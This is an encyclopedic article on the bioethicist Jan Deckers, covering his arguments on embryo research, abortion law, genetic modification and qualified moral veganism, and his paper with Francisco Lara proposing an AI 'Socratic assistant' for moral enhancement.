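# Jan Deckers: bioethics, animal ethics and AI-assisted moral enhancement

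## Education, the Newcastle post and early work in bioethics

Jan Deckers (born 1970) is a bioethicist at Newcastle University in north-east England. Deckers has written about human embryos, abortion and genetic modification, but is best known for *Animal (De)liberation* (2016), a book about eating animals. Readers interested in artificial intelligence are more likely to know Deckers from a paper with Francisco Lara that proposed an AI system that would question people about their moral reasoning, as Socrates did.

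Some terms recur in Deckers's work. Bioethics is the ethics of medicine and the life sciences. Deckers extends it to how we treat all living organisms and complains that bioethicists have often considered only human health. Moral enhancement means making people morally better, whether by education, drugs, brain stimulation or AI. A being has moral status if its interests count morally for its own sake. A moral agent can make moral decisions and bear responsibility for them, which a newborn baby, for instance, cannot do.

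Deckers went to school in Nieuwmoer and Essen, in the north of Belgium, and then studied at the Catholic University of Leuven and the University of St Andrews in Scotland. In the acknowledgements of the 2016 book, Deckers thanks all four institutions and several funders, including the Belgian government, the Student Awards Agency for Scotland, and the Faculty of Divinity and the Department of Moral Philosophy at St Andrews. The early papers draw on both divinity and moral philosophy, discussing doctrines about the soul as well as arguments about statute. The acknowledgements list no degrees, thesis or dates, and these have not been established, nor have the year of the Newcastle appointment and the present job title. Deckers was connected with Newcastle at least as early as a research project of 2003–2004. By September 2006, when a journal's editors had the paper *Are those who subscribe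 to the view that early embryos are persons* (Deckers 2007), the author's address was the Institute of Health and Society in Newcastle's Medical School. *An Overview Of Legal Developments Regarding Embryo Research In Great Britain* (Catholic Medical Quarterly, 2013), a report of a talk to Catholic doctors, describes Deckers as teaching bioethics at the same school.

### Embryos

British law on embryo research goes back to the Warnock Committee, which concluded in 1984 that the human embryo deserved protection but that scientists could experiment on it under safeguards. Parliament passed a law in 1990. On 22 January 2001 it widened the purposes for which embryo research was allowed to include the study of serious disease, and the United Kingdom became the first country to approve embryonic stem cell research.

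Deckers (2005), in *Why current UK legislation on embryo research is immoral*, attacked two justifications that official advisers had offered for the change. One was that early embryos lack the qualities that matter morally. The other was that they have only the potential to become humans who matter. Deckers rejected both and defended what the paper calls "egalitarian speciesism". Speciesism, the practice of giving members of one species more weight than others, is usually a term of reproach in animal ethics, and Deckers took it up openly: all human beings count equally, and from the start of fertilisation they count for more than any non-human being. (The 2005 paper reserves the phrase "moral status" for this highest and equal standing. "Full moral status" is the clearer name for it, since a being can matter for its own sake without mattering as much as a human.)

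The argument starts from the claim that every human being has full moral status, whatever they can do or feel. Its second claim is that a human being exists from fertilisation, and that no difference between a zygote (the fertilised egg) and a newborn child is morally relevant. If both claims hold, destroying an embryo for research is as hard to justify as killing anyone else for research.

Most of Deckers's argument is a rebuttal of reasons for drawing the line later. In the 2013 talk, Deckers sorted the reasons given in Parliament into four kinds, of which the argument from probability is the easiest to answer. Some people infer that destroying an embryo matters less because many embryos die before they implant in the womb or soon after. But a poor chance of survival does not ordinarily make it more acceptable to kill someone, and nobody can tell in advance which embryos will die. On potentiality,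 Deckers pointed out that we do not rank a young child below an older person for having realised less of their potential.

Deckers's reply on sentience is weaker. According to Catholic Medical Quarterly, he observed that an amoeba reacts to noxious stimuli without a nervous system, and that a few people cannot feel pain for medical reasons yet have the same moral standing as everyone else. Those people still see, hope and enjoy things, so they are not a counterexample to the view that moral standing requires the capacity for some kind of experience. And if an amoeba's reaction is evidence of feeling, it supports giving an embryo only the same standing as an amoeba.

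The last kind of argument, from ensoulment, led to a published exchange with the philosopher Jason Eberl, who had argued in 2000, from the metaphysics of Thomas Aquinas, that early embryos are not yet persons. For Aquinas, the rational soul is the form of a human body, something like its blueprint, so the question is when a body suited to such a soul exists. Eberl held that the early embryo has only a passive potentiality to become a person, lacks a settled identity and has a low chance of developing further. In *Why Eberl is wrong* (2007), Deckers replied that the embryo's potentiality is plausibly active, because the embryo directs its own growth. He argued that neither kind of identity Eberl required, a unique genetic one and an ongoing one, is necessary for having a soul, and that the embryo has the ongoing kind anyway. He also argued that a low chance of further development does not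 show what kind of thing an embryo is.

Eberl (2007), in *A Thomistic Perspective on the Beginning of Personhood*, conceded most of this, but two disagreements remained. Eberl now wrote that an embryo needs a womb as an astronaut needs a spacesuit, and that an astronaut whose suit fails has not lost the capacity to breathe. There is also evidence that the cells of an early embryo communicate and develop in a co-ordinated way, as the parts of one organism would.

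The first was about twins. Deckers had written that identical twins were both the same embryo in their earliest days, and that this does not threaten the continuing identity of either. Eberl objected that this puts two souls in one body before the embryo splits. Deckers's view also has a logical problem. If each twin is the same individual as the original embryo, then the twins are the same individual as each other, which they are not. Eberl proposed instead that the embryo sheds a cluster of cells, which then receives a new soul. On this account, one twin is the original and the other is new, though nobody could find out which is which.

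They also differed over where souls come from. Deckers thought that sperm and egg could unite without divine help, and that anyone who invokes God here could invoke God to explain anything. Eberl replied that, for Aquinas, intellect exceeds the powers of matter, so a critic must explain how a purely material process could produce an immaterial soul.

Deckers won the larger point, but *Why Eberl is wrong* shows only what follows if the soul is whatever organises a human being's activities and if anything with such a soul is a person. A reader who takes personhood to depend on consciousness has no reason to accept either assumption. That reader is closer to the philosopher Dan Brock, who had accused people who give early embryos full moral status of inconsistency, and had doubted that the view is rational when it rests on religion. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, an online index of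 philosophy papers, Deckers rejected both charges and replied to the second that Brock had given no argument that a religious position is less rational than a secular one. That reply is fair, but it defends the right to hold the view without giving anyone a new reason to adopt it.

In *New publication* (Deckers, 2023), a blog post that summarises a textbook on health care ethics and law, Deckers acknowledges the gap. Deckers still concludes that all human beings are equal and that the arguments behind British law do not support that law, but concedes that undermining the case against the embryo does not make a convincing case for it. The positive case is much milder than the 2005 title: Deckers expresses discomfort with valuing some human beings more than others and suggests that ultrasound images may help people to empathise with embryos and fetuses.

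### The abortion proposal

In *The Right to Life and Abortion Legislation in England and Wales*, Deckers (2010) used the same premise to propose a detailed new law. The proposal gives unborn human beings a *prima facie* right to life from conception, meaning a right that holds unless something weightier overrides it. Deckers rejected a House of Lords committee's assumption that anyone who gave embryos full human rights must oppose every act that destroys them, and much of the paper discusses when the right can be overridden.

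It gives way most clearly when pregnancy threatens the woman's life. Here Deckers would go further than existing law, which decriminalises abortion on certain grounds but gives no woman a right to one. He would give her a positive right, meaning a right to be given help, and no suitably qualified professional could refuse on grounds of conscience. He reasons that it is better to save one life than to risk losing both, and that she has responsibilities and fears which the fetus does not have, but he does not rank her above the fetus.

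Deckers said he was unsure about abortions that would prevent "grave permanent injury" to a woman's health. He thought some might be justifiable, particularly where the woman did not consent to intercourse or did not know that it could lead to pregnancy, and that there should be slightly more room for them early in pregnancy. He would let professionals decline to perform these abortions if they referred the woman to someone willing, whereas the existing law allowed no conscientious objection in such cases.

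Elsewhere the proposal is far more restrictive:

- The ground of serious fetal disability would go, because it discriminates. To the objection that some lives are too miserable to begin, Deckers answered that the same reasoning would license killing disabled infants, and with better warrant, since doctors can judge a condition more accurately after birth.
- Doctors could end a pregnancy after viability (the point at which the fetus could survive outside the womb) only by delivering the child alive, unless that carried a significant risk of death or of serious, lasting harm.
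- Contraceptives that might stop an embryo from implanting would be banned, and pills taken after intercourse to prevent implantation would be available only on the legal grounds for abortion.
- Except in an emergency, the woman would have to attend a counselling meeting with at least two other people, one of them a health professional and one a layperson who knew the law. These two would have to agree that a legal ground applied. The father would receive an invitation but have no veto.

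The third item covers much more than what most people call abortion, and Deckers openly accepted this. He argued that if there is no moral difference between an embryo before implantation and one after, the law should not treat them differently.

On conscience, the paper replies to the philosopher Julian Savulescu, who held that doctors should provide whatever abortions the law entitles women to, whatever their own beliefs. Deckers pointed out that the law created no such entitlement. Even if it did, he argued, the state could be obliged to provide abortions without every doctor being obliged to perform them, so long as enough doctors were willing.

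One can accept the premise about the embryo and still reject the plan, because a right to life need not include a right to use someone else's body. Deckers comes close to this point in saying that pregnancy "singles out" one woman, since only she can keep the fetus alive before viability, whereas anyone can look after a newborn. But Deckers gives this much weight only if she did not consent to intercourse or did not know it might lead to pregnancy. The plan therefore depends on a second premise, that a woman who knowingly risks pregnancy has accepted some responsibility for the result. A critic may well deny that this is true of a woman who took care not to conceive. Deckers conceded that few scholars in England and Wales appeared to share even the first premise.

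The position has hardly changed. Deckers repeated its main elements in 2023, this time for the United Kingdom as a whole, and added that any change in the law should depend on a valid democratic process.

### Genetic modification and Whitehead

In 2005 Deckers published a study of the common complaint that genetic modification (GM) is unnatural. Deckers examined responses to the complaint from a government department, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics and the plant scientist Nigel Halford, and found that none had criticised it convincingly. Some of the evidence came from the Newcastle project of 2003–2004, which brought scientists and non-scientists together in facilitated one-to-one conversations about environmental questions. Some of the scientists who rejected the complaint struggled to do so consistently. Deckers read this as a clash between two worldviews, one of which treats the non-human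 world much more as a set of instruments. On this reading, people who call GM unnatural are objecting to that attitude, of which GM is one expression, and policy-makers who answer only with facts about genes have missed the point. The reading is plausible, but "unnatural" is also a vague word, and a scientist might struggle with it in conversation without holding a second worldview.

Deckers's worldview owes a great deal to Alfred North Whitehead (1861–1947), the English mathematician who turned to philosophy. Whitehead opposed dualism, the doctrine that mind and matter are two separate kinds of thing. The Whitehead Encyclopedia's *Nonhuman Animal Rights* explains that he did so partly because he feared that dualism leads easily to materialism. He held instead that the basic realities are momentary experiences and that there is no absolute gap between the living and the non-living. He placed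 animals and humans on one scale, with humans partly transcending the rest. His view is a form of panexperientialism, which holds that experience is found to some degree throughout nature and not only in animals with brains.

By 2004, in an article on Christianity and ecological ethics, Deckers was using the idea to criticise strong anthropocentrism, the view that only humans matter in their own right. If everything in nature has some experience of its own, nothing in it is a mere object. The idea also makes the remark about the amoeba less odd, and it would give Deckers an answer to Eberl about souls, whether or not Deckers intended one, because a mind that develops from matter is less puzzling if matter has always had experience.

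The view that everything has experience seems to give no guidance about what to eat. Deckers (2011) addressed this problem in *Should Whiteheadians Be Vegetarians?*, arguing that Whitehead, who ate meat, was inconsistent with his own philosophy. He agreed with three later followers of Whitehead, Charles Birch, John Cobb and Jay McDaniel, in putting animals before other organisms, but thought that Birch and Cobb did not do justice to animals' lives and that McDaniel had no convincing argument for even a minimal moral vegetarianism.

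Daniel Dombrowski, who had also used Whitehead's philosophy to defend animal rights, replied in the journal's next issue with *A Response to Deckers* (Dombrowski, 2011), which he described as "mostly" positive. It concerned Deckers's examination of Dombrowski's case, which rests partly on the argument from marginal cases. According to this argument, if humans who cannot reason have rights, then animals with similar abilities should have them too. Egalitarian speciesism blocks that inference because, on Deckers's view, no human being's standing depends on abilities. Deckers therefore needs another basis for what people owe to animals.

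## The case against eating animal products

In *Animal (De)liberation*, Deckers bases his case against eating animals on human health. He argues that most people harm their own health by eating animals, provided that health includes moral character, and that the law should stop most of them from doing so.

Deckers developed this argument over several years. In 2010 he proposed taxing all goods in proportion to the risks they pose to health. By 2013, in the article *In defence of the vegan project*, he was defending a legal ban on most consumption of animal products. The Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds health research, paid for an international conference on the subject in September 2014 and later for the book's publication.

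### Health as the basic interest

Deckers holds that health is the only thing that should matter in bioethics. He means "holistic" health, which includes physical, mental and moral health. Moral health consists of the virtues, values and attitudes a person needs to act well. He thinks every moral agent has an unconditional duty to look after their health in this wide sense. Since nobody can be morally healthy while neglecting others, the duty extends to other people, future generations and other organisms, and it may even require someone to sacrifice their physical health.

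Deckers compares actions by their global health impacts (GHIs), which are their good and bad effects on the health of all living things, and holds that people should minimise the bad ones. Omissions count as actions, so doing nothing can also be wrong. The duty is not impartial, and a parent may have to help their own child before two children of strangers. Deckers calls the GHI a unit of measurement, but in practice someone has to judge which interest matters most.

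The first chapter of the book considers only harms to people. World meat consumption rose from about 71 million tonnes in 1961 to 302 million in 2012. Deckers gives four reasons why farming on this scale spreads zoonoses, diseases that pass between animals and humans. There are more animals to infect, breeding has made them genetically alike and less resilient, most live in crowded conditions, and transport carries infections further and faster. Farmed animals also receive about half of the world's antibiotics, often to prevent disease or speed up growth, which encourages resistant bacteria. A Dutch study found MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics, in nearly 27% of pig farmers but only 0.19% of people who had no contact with farmed animals.

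According to Torres Aldave's (2017) Spanish-language review, *Reseña de Jan Deckers (2016): Animal (De)Liberation*, Deckers also concluded in this chapter that diets with farmed animal products degrade more land, that a vegan diet could save large amounts of water in many situations, and that industrial livestock farming adds significantly to greenhouse gas emissions, though estimates vary.

This is a strong case against industrial farming and for eating much less meat, but a weak one against eating sheep raised on hillsides where no crops will grow. Deckers notes that some animals turn grass, which people cannot digest, into food. He needs an argument about the animals themselves to justify eating almost no meat.

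### Pain, killing and kinship

The best-known argument of that kind comes from the philosopher Peter Singer, whose *Animal Liberation* appeared in 1975. Singer holds that similar interests deserve equal consideration regardless of species, and that the suffering of farmed animals matters far more than the pleasure of eating them. Deckers agrees that the suffering is terrible. He worked on chicken, pig and dairy farms, and describes pulling hens out of cages by one foot to load them for slaughter. He also agrees that people should inflict as little pain as they can when they choose their food. But in *The Ethics of Qualified Moral Veganism*, the book's second chapter, Deckers (2016) denies that this alone gives anyone a duty to be vegan.

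Painless killing is a problem for a case based on suffering. At a conference in Utrecht in 2012, Singer asked whether it would be wrong to walk up to a cow in a field and kill her with a well-aimed shot. He had long called such cases a "real difficulty". He answers that killing is worse when the victim is self-aware and makes plans for the future, but Deckers objects that this gives newborn babies too little protection. A concern with suffering also gives no reason to refuse to eat an animal that has died naturally.

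Growing crops kills animals too. Managed pasture in the south of England holds about 354 earthworms per square metre. Ploughing may halve that number, and it also kills voles and mice. Someone who eats a few cattle reared entirely on grass may therefore cause fewer deaths than some vegans do. Because Deckers follows Whitehead in thinking that plants have experiences, though less rich ones than animals have, he cannot justify eating plants by saying that they feel nothing.

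What Singer leaves out, in Deckers's view, is kinship. Deckers argues that people have three interests that they ought to act on:

- A speciesist interest in putting human beings first, as in his work on embryos.
- An "animalist" interest in giving animals more significance than other organisms, because animals are closer kin.
- An "evolutionist" interest in giving more significance to the animals most closely related to us.

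All three continue after the other being's death. The main support for this is how people regard human corpses. A dead person has no interests left to harm, and eating the body might spare other creatures, yet few people think we should eat it. Deckers infers that being human matters in itself, and extends this to animals by pointing out that many people would refuse to eat a dead pet.

In his most vivid example, some vegans driving to their allotments to pick food for a party accidentally kill a deer, and the driver proposes a barbecue. Deckers argues that Singer should agree, if he is consistent, since the deer is already dead and harvesting vegetables might hurt more animals. Deckers himself thinks the vegans should leave the deer uneaten. Readers who share his sense that the barbecue is surreal have a reason to consider more than suffering, but a follower of Singer can accept the barbecue.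 Deckers also cites research that found that food taboos apply to animal products far more often than to anything else. That evidence is mixed, because people who refuse to eat some animals often eat others, sometimes of the same species.

### The duty, its exceptions and lab-grown meat

The resulting position, qualified moral veganism, makes a vegan diet the default for most people but allows animal products where avoiding them would do more harm. Deckers's exceptions include some Inuit, people with AIDS who cannot get enough suitable plant food, landless people in India who depend on a cow that grazes on public land, and islanders with poor soil, who may eat mussels. He cautiously allows honey if the beekeeper avoids killing bees and takes only what they do not need. He does not allow exceptions for convenience, so he thinks a vegan in a restaurant without vegan food should still avoid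 animal products.

Deckers objects to lab-grown meat, such as the burger that a team from Maastricht University grew from a cow's muscle stem cells and presented in August 2013. Its developers hope to dispense with animal products in the growth medium. If they succeed, someone who objects only to suffering and killing would have little reason to oppose it, but Deckers still would. He asks readers to imagine meat grown from the cells of a consenting human, which would hurt nobody but which he thinks people should normally refuse. Lab-grown beef seems to him a milder case of the same thing, because it perpetuates the idea that animals' bodies are food. He also thinks it unnatural, since these cells do not grow into meat outside a body without human help.

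Even so, he supports developing it as the lesser evil, because many people will not give up meat and the law does not require them to. He adds that it could feed pet cats, if they cannot thrive without meat. He remains cautious because spending the money on something else might reduce suffering more.

### The proposed ban

Deckers considers three ways to change what people eat. He favours education but doubts it is enough, since many smokers stopped exposing others to their smoke only when the law changed. People who give up meat also remain exposed to the diseases and climate change that other people's diets help to cause. He thinks higher prices would help, starting with an end to subsidies for the most harmful products, but notes that people still fish for bluefin tuna in great numbers even though its price has risen steeply. He also objects to responding to a serious wrong by charging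 for it, and observes that nobody would tackle child sexual abuse by making it expensive.

Deckers's political aim, which he calls the vegan project, is a qualified ban on eating animal products through national and international law. He wants the ban to come about democratically, though he writes that if he were a dictator he would introduce it at once, unless it seemed likely to do more harm than good, for instance by provoking violent resistance. He maintains that the harms to people described in the first chapter would justify a ban even if we owed animals nothing. Those harms would justify a narrower ban, covering the most damaging products and exempting some grass-fed and wild meat.

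Deckers answers three objections. One is that people are not ready, to which he replies that many would be if they were consistent. Under the preamble to a 2010 European Union directive, researchers should use animals only where no alternative is available. If the same rule applied to food, most Europeans would have to stop eating meat. He also points to Palitana, an Indian city of about 65,000 people, which banned the slaughter of animals and the sale of meat and eggs in 2014 after some 200 Jain monks went on hunger strike. But people could also become consistent by relaxing the rules on animal research, and Palitana's ban grew out of a religious tradition of non-violence that few other cities share.

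The other two objections come from Simon Fairlie's *Meat: A Benign Extravagance* (2010). Fairlie argues that livestock are a buffer against famine, because after a bad harvest people can eat both the animals and the grain meant for them. Deckers gives three good answers: states could store grain, people could eat crops now grown for alcohol or fuel, and farmers could still keep animals where food supplies depended on it. He also hypothesizes that wild and feral animals would multiply and provide some meat, though he concedes that they may be harder to catch and distribute.

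Fairlie also worries that a vegan countryside would cut people off from nature, because farmers would need enormous fences, like the one around the Glastonbury music festival, to protect their crops from a larger number of wild animals. Deckers has the stronger argument here. He accepts that there would be more fencing and some killing of pests, but livestock farms have fences too, and he thinks it better to fence wild animals out than to fence domesticated ones in. He adds that modern farming has already alienated animals from nature by breeding turkeys that cannot mate and cattle that can hardly give birth unaided.

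### What people in Newcastle and Oldham said

In the fourth chapter, Deckers considers whether other people's views reveal something he has missed. Some of the material comes from the Newcastle project that also informed his study of genetic modification. He and four colleagues recruited six environmental scientists from the university and, by writing to people on the electoral register, six residents of relatively deprived areas. Five pairs discussed animals and biodiversity, answering questions from a researcher, Nicola Thompson. Deckers also asked 21 philosophy students on an environmental ethics module to answer in writing whether they were vegetarian or vegan and whether they should be. Three were vegetarian and none was vegan.

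The remaining material comes from six slaughterhouse workers in Oldham, near Manchester. Deckers took their words from *Slaughterhouse: The Task of Blood*, a documentary by Brian Hill that BBC Two broadcast on 4 July 2005. He did not interview the workers himself.

He sorted all this into themes. The staff, students and residents spoke of taste, health, tradition and what human bodies are designed for, and some argued that animals eat each other or would not exist if people did not eat them. Several were uneasy. One student thought it clearly wrong to keep an animal for personal gain but did not want to give up milk. A participant called Barry in the book compared paying someone to slaughter animals with paying the police to patrol the streets. The slaughterhouse workers spoke instead of the power of doing what few people are allowed to do, facing a reality that others avoid, having fun,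 killing skilfully, and religious permission.

Such material can show what kinds of reasons people give and where they feel torn, but not how common those reasons are. The groups were small, the students had chosen to study environmental ethics, and the film-makers decided which of the workers' remarks to broadcast. Nobody asked the participants about qualified moral veganism. Deckers used his own theory to judge their reasons when he concluded that they did not defeat his position.

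### The reviewers and the 2017 reply

Carlo Alvaro, writing in Bibliotekos' *Abolition of Meat* (2019), found the argument convincing. Other reviewers were more critical, and Deckers (2017) answered four of them in *Why "Animal (De)liberation" survives early criticism and is pivotal to public health*. He began by saying that he does not claim to be certain of any of his moral views.

Torres Aldave, a political liberal, doubted that health matters more than freedom. He thought that the state should be reasonably neutral where citizens deeply disagree, and preferred education and higher prices to a ban. Deckers replied that no state is neutral, and that Torres Aldave himself was open to banning the cruellest treatment of animals. This is a fair point, but a liberal can ban what nearly everyone condemns and still refuse to enforce a disputed idea of health. Deckers's argument is stronger when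 he appeals to harm to other people, which liberals also accept as a reason for laws.

Torres Aldave also found holistic health too vague. If it includes psychological health, he asked, shouldn't the suffering of the many people who would lose their freedom to choose what they eat count against a ban? Deckers answered that moral health comes first, and that people damage it when they put their freedom to choose above interests that ought to prevail. This makes the argument circular, because Deckers was meant to use health to decide which interests should prevail, but his answer requires us to know that before we can judge who is healthy.

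Linnea Laestadius, an American scholar who had worked with Deckers and commented on the book before publication, wanted to know more about why concern for animals is essential to human health, what a ban would look like and how to calculate GHIs. Deckers largely agreed, saying he was still unsure how much weight different organisms should have and hoped later research would refine the calculations. This is a serious gap in a proposal to change the criminal or commercial law of whole countries.

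Alejandra Mancilla, in an encyclopedia article on veganism, discussed the objections that vegan diets do not always minimise harm and that veganism is only one choice among many, depending on circumstances. Deckers answered both objections by pointing out that his exceptions already allow for them. Mancilla also reported the view that refusing meat denies our own animality, and Deckers rightly replied that this does not follow.

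The most searching critic was Eze Paez (2017), who argued in *The pitfalls of qualified moral veganism* that the theory is underdeveloped, that its appeal to biological relatedness has implausible implications, and that the method behind the ban is problematic. Deckers replied to the objection about method that the ban could be right even if few people agreed with it. Paez also asked why the reasoning about relatedness would not justify favouring one's own race. Deckers had granted that people have some interest in doing so, but held that a greater interest in equality overrides it, because people of different races can agree to treat each other as equals and animals cannot join such an agreement. In 2017 he added that if some members of a group can agree, this protects every member, whatever their own abilities. This reply condemns racism, but for an odd reason, since Deckers accepts that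 racism would not be a moral problem if nobody of another race could question it. Most people would say that racism wrongs its victims whether or not they can object.

Paez also asked why kinship should still count once an animal is dead. Deckers admitted that he could not answer unless people have a natural aversion to eating their close relatives. He believes that they do and that appetite often overrides it, but he acknowledged that research would have to establish whether everyone shares it. Without that aversion, he would have no reason to object to eating the deer, and his veganism would differ much less from Singer's concern with suffering and killing.

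## The 2017 visit and the Socratic assistant paper

Francisco Lara came to Newcastle's medical school as a visiting researcher in 2017. He is a professor of philosophy at the University of Granada and has directed a research group on the ethics of technology since 2004. Deckers and Lara (2023) trace their collaboration to this visit in the introduction to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a book they edited. They recall that both had long been interested in using biotechnology to enhance people and saw serious problems with it, but thought that people's moral skills needed improving.

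During the visit, Lara and Deckers began a paper, *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, with money from a Spanish government project on AI and the biotechnology of moral enhancement. The paper appeared online in February 2019 and in the journal *Neuroethics* in 2020. They do not say who wrote which part, so nobody can credit any one argument to Deckers alone. They wrote before ChatGPT and use "artificial intelligence" to mean a system that gathers information from sensors and databases and processes it for its user.

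### Drugs and brain stimulation

Religion, education and literature have been slow to make people better, and Lara and Deckers think biology is part of the reason. Studies have found that identical twins resemble each other in altruism much more than fraternal twins do. Some philosophers therefore propose changing people's biology with substances such as oxytocin and serotonin or with magnetic stimulation of the brain. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that such changes are urgently needed because human morality evolved for a very different kind of society.

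Lara and Deckers list the usual objections. Such treatments may damage health, autonomy or personal identity, and they may increase empathy only towards some people. If treatment is voluntary, people who refuse it can take advantage of those who accept. Lara and Deckers add that the approach is too simple. Trusting people or co-operating with them is not always good, since some are untrustworthy, and a moral person also has to interpret situations, deliberate well and have reasons for acting. They conclude that it is "reckless" to defend even voluntary treatment while we know so little about the biology of moral behaviour.

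This is a good argument against a drug that only makes people more trusting, but it does not rule out combining a drug with better reasoning. It also creates a difficulty for their own proposal, because if biology limits altruism, a method that leaves biology alone will face the same limit.

### Leaving moral decisions to machines

Lara and Deckers use the term "exhaustive enhancement" for letting AI make people's moral decisions for them. A brain implant might control people's actions directly, or a machine or government might punish anyone who disobeyed the AI. The philosopher Eric Dietrich went further, proposing that humans should let ethical robots replace them, which would be free of our evolved selfishness.

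Lara and Deckers make five objections. The first is that people disagree about which moral theory the machine should follow. Building one machine for utilitarians and another for their opponents would make this worse, because people who had handed over their decisions could no longer reach agreement by arguing. Designers cannot simply copy public opinion either. Researchers on the Moral Machine project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked over two million people what driverless cars should do in moral dilemmas, and the answers varied significantly between cultures.

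Lara and Deckers also object that machines go wrong, because programmers make mistakes and a short circuit can damage even a well-designed system. Their third objection is that no computer is a moral agent, which they use against the possible reply that a superior moral agent would correct its own faults. They illustrate this objection with a story about shellfish.

Geoff, whose family ate mussels every Friday night when he was growing up, thinks it is fine to eat them. He finds some on a beach and cooks them. A computer could simulate his reasoning that people may eat mussels, he is a person, and so, to be consistent, he may eat them too. But Lara and Deckers think the computer would apply the principle of consistency only if someone had programmed it to. They use Kant's distinction between analytic judgements, which are true by definition ("all bodies are extended"), and synthetic ones,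 which are not ("all bodies are heavy"). "It is good to be consistent" is synthetic, because someone who denies it makes no logical error. They argue that a computer can only mimic synthetic judgements because logic does not settle them.

In a second version of the story, the animals look like mussels but belong to a species nobody has seen before. Geoff can compare them with mussels, but he should not decide in advance which similarities matter, because the animals may surprise him. They might even speak to him as he is about to drop them into boiling water, and touch him so much that he changes his mind. Lara and Deckers, who know of no computer more sensitive to human moral interests than a deckchair, say that a computer relies on parameters someone specified beforehand and lacks the emotional sensitivity to see why this matters.

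As a description of what computers can do, this is now badly out of date. Modern language models learn from vast amounts of text, not from a list of morally relevant features, and they would very probably treat a shellfish's ability to talk as a reason not to cook it. Lara and Deckers could still say that moral judgement requires feeling, so a machine without feelings only imitates it. Better performance does not refute that, but they assert it more than they argue for it, and someone who wants good advice may not care whether the adviser has feelings.

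The story may owe something to Deckers, who had already discussed when islanders may eat mussels, but that is only an inference.

The fourth objection is that obeying a machine would stop moral progress. Many people in the nineteenth century accepted views about slavery and the role of women that few would defend now, and a machine built then would have preserved them. Following John Stuart Mill, Lara and Deckers argue that progress needs dissent. The objection assumes that the machine could not revise its own values, so it depends on the third.

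Lara and Deckers argue that leaving decisions to machines would mean the death of morality, whether or not people can tell right from wrong. People who cannot would be obeying the machine on blind faith, while those who can would lose the ability through lack of practice, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls moral deskilling. They might also lose the moral understanding, developed through practice, that Aristotle thought essential to a good life.

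This objection matters most today because it holds even if machines reason better than we do. It assumes that good conduct is worth having because it reflects a better agent, which is only partly true. If a machine saves someone from an assault, that person has little reason to regret that the attacker did not become a better person first.

### Advisers that start from the user's values

Auxiliary enhancement leaves the decision to the user. In *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, Savulescu and Maslen (2015) proposed a system that recommends actions based on the user's own moral values, which the user would choose from a list and rank. They thought this would respect pluralism and increase autonomy.

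Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) developed the idea in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that people often fall short of their own standards because they lack time or information. Someone who cares about the environment may not know which bin to use for an empty cup, and someone who cares about animals may choose eggs by the picture on the box. The proposed adviser would find the missing information and tell them. Users could also choose a ready-made version, such as one designed by Catholic experts, and every version would contain basic "moral filters" to stop it from recommending, for example, theft or killing.

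Lara and Deckers think this still leaves the user too passive. Once the values are set, the user only has to accept or reject the answer, without needing to understand how it follows from those values. If the machine broke down, the user might decide no better than before. They also object that the system does not encourage people to question the values they started with. People are often reluctant to change their values, and may be more so when a reliable machine has based its advice on them. Savulescu and Maslen had acknowledged that such a machine might encourage deference instead of "deeper reflection".

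Both criticisms are fair for a machine that only recommends restaurants, but less fair for Giubilini and Savulescu's full proposal. Their adviser could question users to help them work out their moral goals. They also expect some of its advice to be unwelcome, and think this would be useful. A utilitarian advised to give away most of his income might give a third instead, or might decide that he is not a utilitarian after all. Their adviser therefore differs from a Socratic assistant partly in degree.

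Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, had already criticised Savulescu and Maslen on different grounds, arguing that their system was not robust enough to guide what users do. He proposed a machine that would present arguments from theories such as Kantianism and utilitarianism. Lara and Deckers want a machine that mainly asks for the user's arguments.

### The Socratic assistant

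In Plato's dialogues, Socrates questions people until they see the faults in their own answers, and compares himself to a midwife who helps others give birth to their knowledge. Lara and Deckers adopt this method, but not Plato's idea that the knowledge comes from previous lives. In their proposal, the user gives the first answer, the machine questions it, and the user decides. The aim is to teach people to reason, so that they depend less on the machine.

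Earlier teaching software had done something similar. One program told the true story of Dax Cowart, who suffered severe burns and wanted doctors to stop treating him. It repeatedly asked students whether the doctors should let him die, and showed them interviews with Cowart, his mother, his lawyer and medical staff that might change their minds. Lara and Deckers wanted a system that could discuss any moral question through a voice assistant, and gave it six functions.

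To take an example that is not from the paper, suppose Maria says it is wrong to give money to people who beg, because they only spend it on alcohol.

- To provide empirical support, the assistant would look for research on how people who beg spend their money, and tell Maria if it contradicted her.
- To improve conceptual clarity, it would ask what she means by "wrong". She might mean that giving does harm, or only that she has no duty to give.
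- To help her with logic, it might point out that she is generalising from two men outside the station. It might also ask why she gives birthday money to a brother who spends it on beer.
- To test whether her view is ethically plausible, it would describe what the main moral theories imply about begging and tell her if her view departed sharply from common sense.
- To make her aware of her personal limitations, it would use sensors to monitor her body and surroundings. If she had slept badly and missed lunch, it might warn her that this was a poor time to decide.
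- To help her carry out her decision, it would give practical advice. If she decided to support a homeless hostel instead, it could find one and explain how it uses donations.

Many of the questions that Lara and Deckers suggest are very simple, such as "Why? And why?" and "Is this your last reason?" A current chatbot could easily ask them. Monitoring someone's hormones and mental states would be harder, and many people would refuse to allow it. In its sixth function, the machine would advise users on which behaviour best fits the moral position they have adopted. This is hard to distinguish from the auxiliary systems that Lara and Deckers criticise, except that Maria would have had to defend her position first.

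### Whether better reasoning changes behaviour

Maria might realise that she should give to the hostel and still keep her money. Lara and Deckers call this a fair objection. People fail to act on their judgements because of strong emotions or a weak will, and the assistant, unlike a drug, does not directly affect either.

They reply that it might do so indirectly. Good arguments can persuade people to change their values, and virtual reality could help users imagine how their actions affect people far away. They also predict that an AI system would persuade people better than a human could, because people trust effective advisers and know that machines lack some human failings. Designers could increase this trust by publishing the system's record of success or by giving it a personality like the user's. Finally, people may feel prouder of decisions they make themselves.

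In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) agree that Socratic dialogue can improve motivation indirectly, by making people more sensitive to what is at stake and more critical of their own positions. But this argument is philosophical and has less support from experiments.

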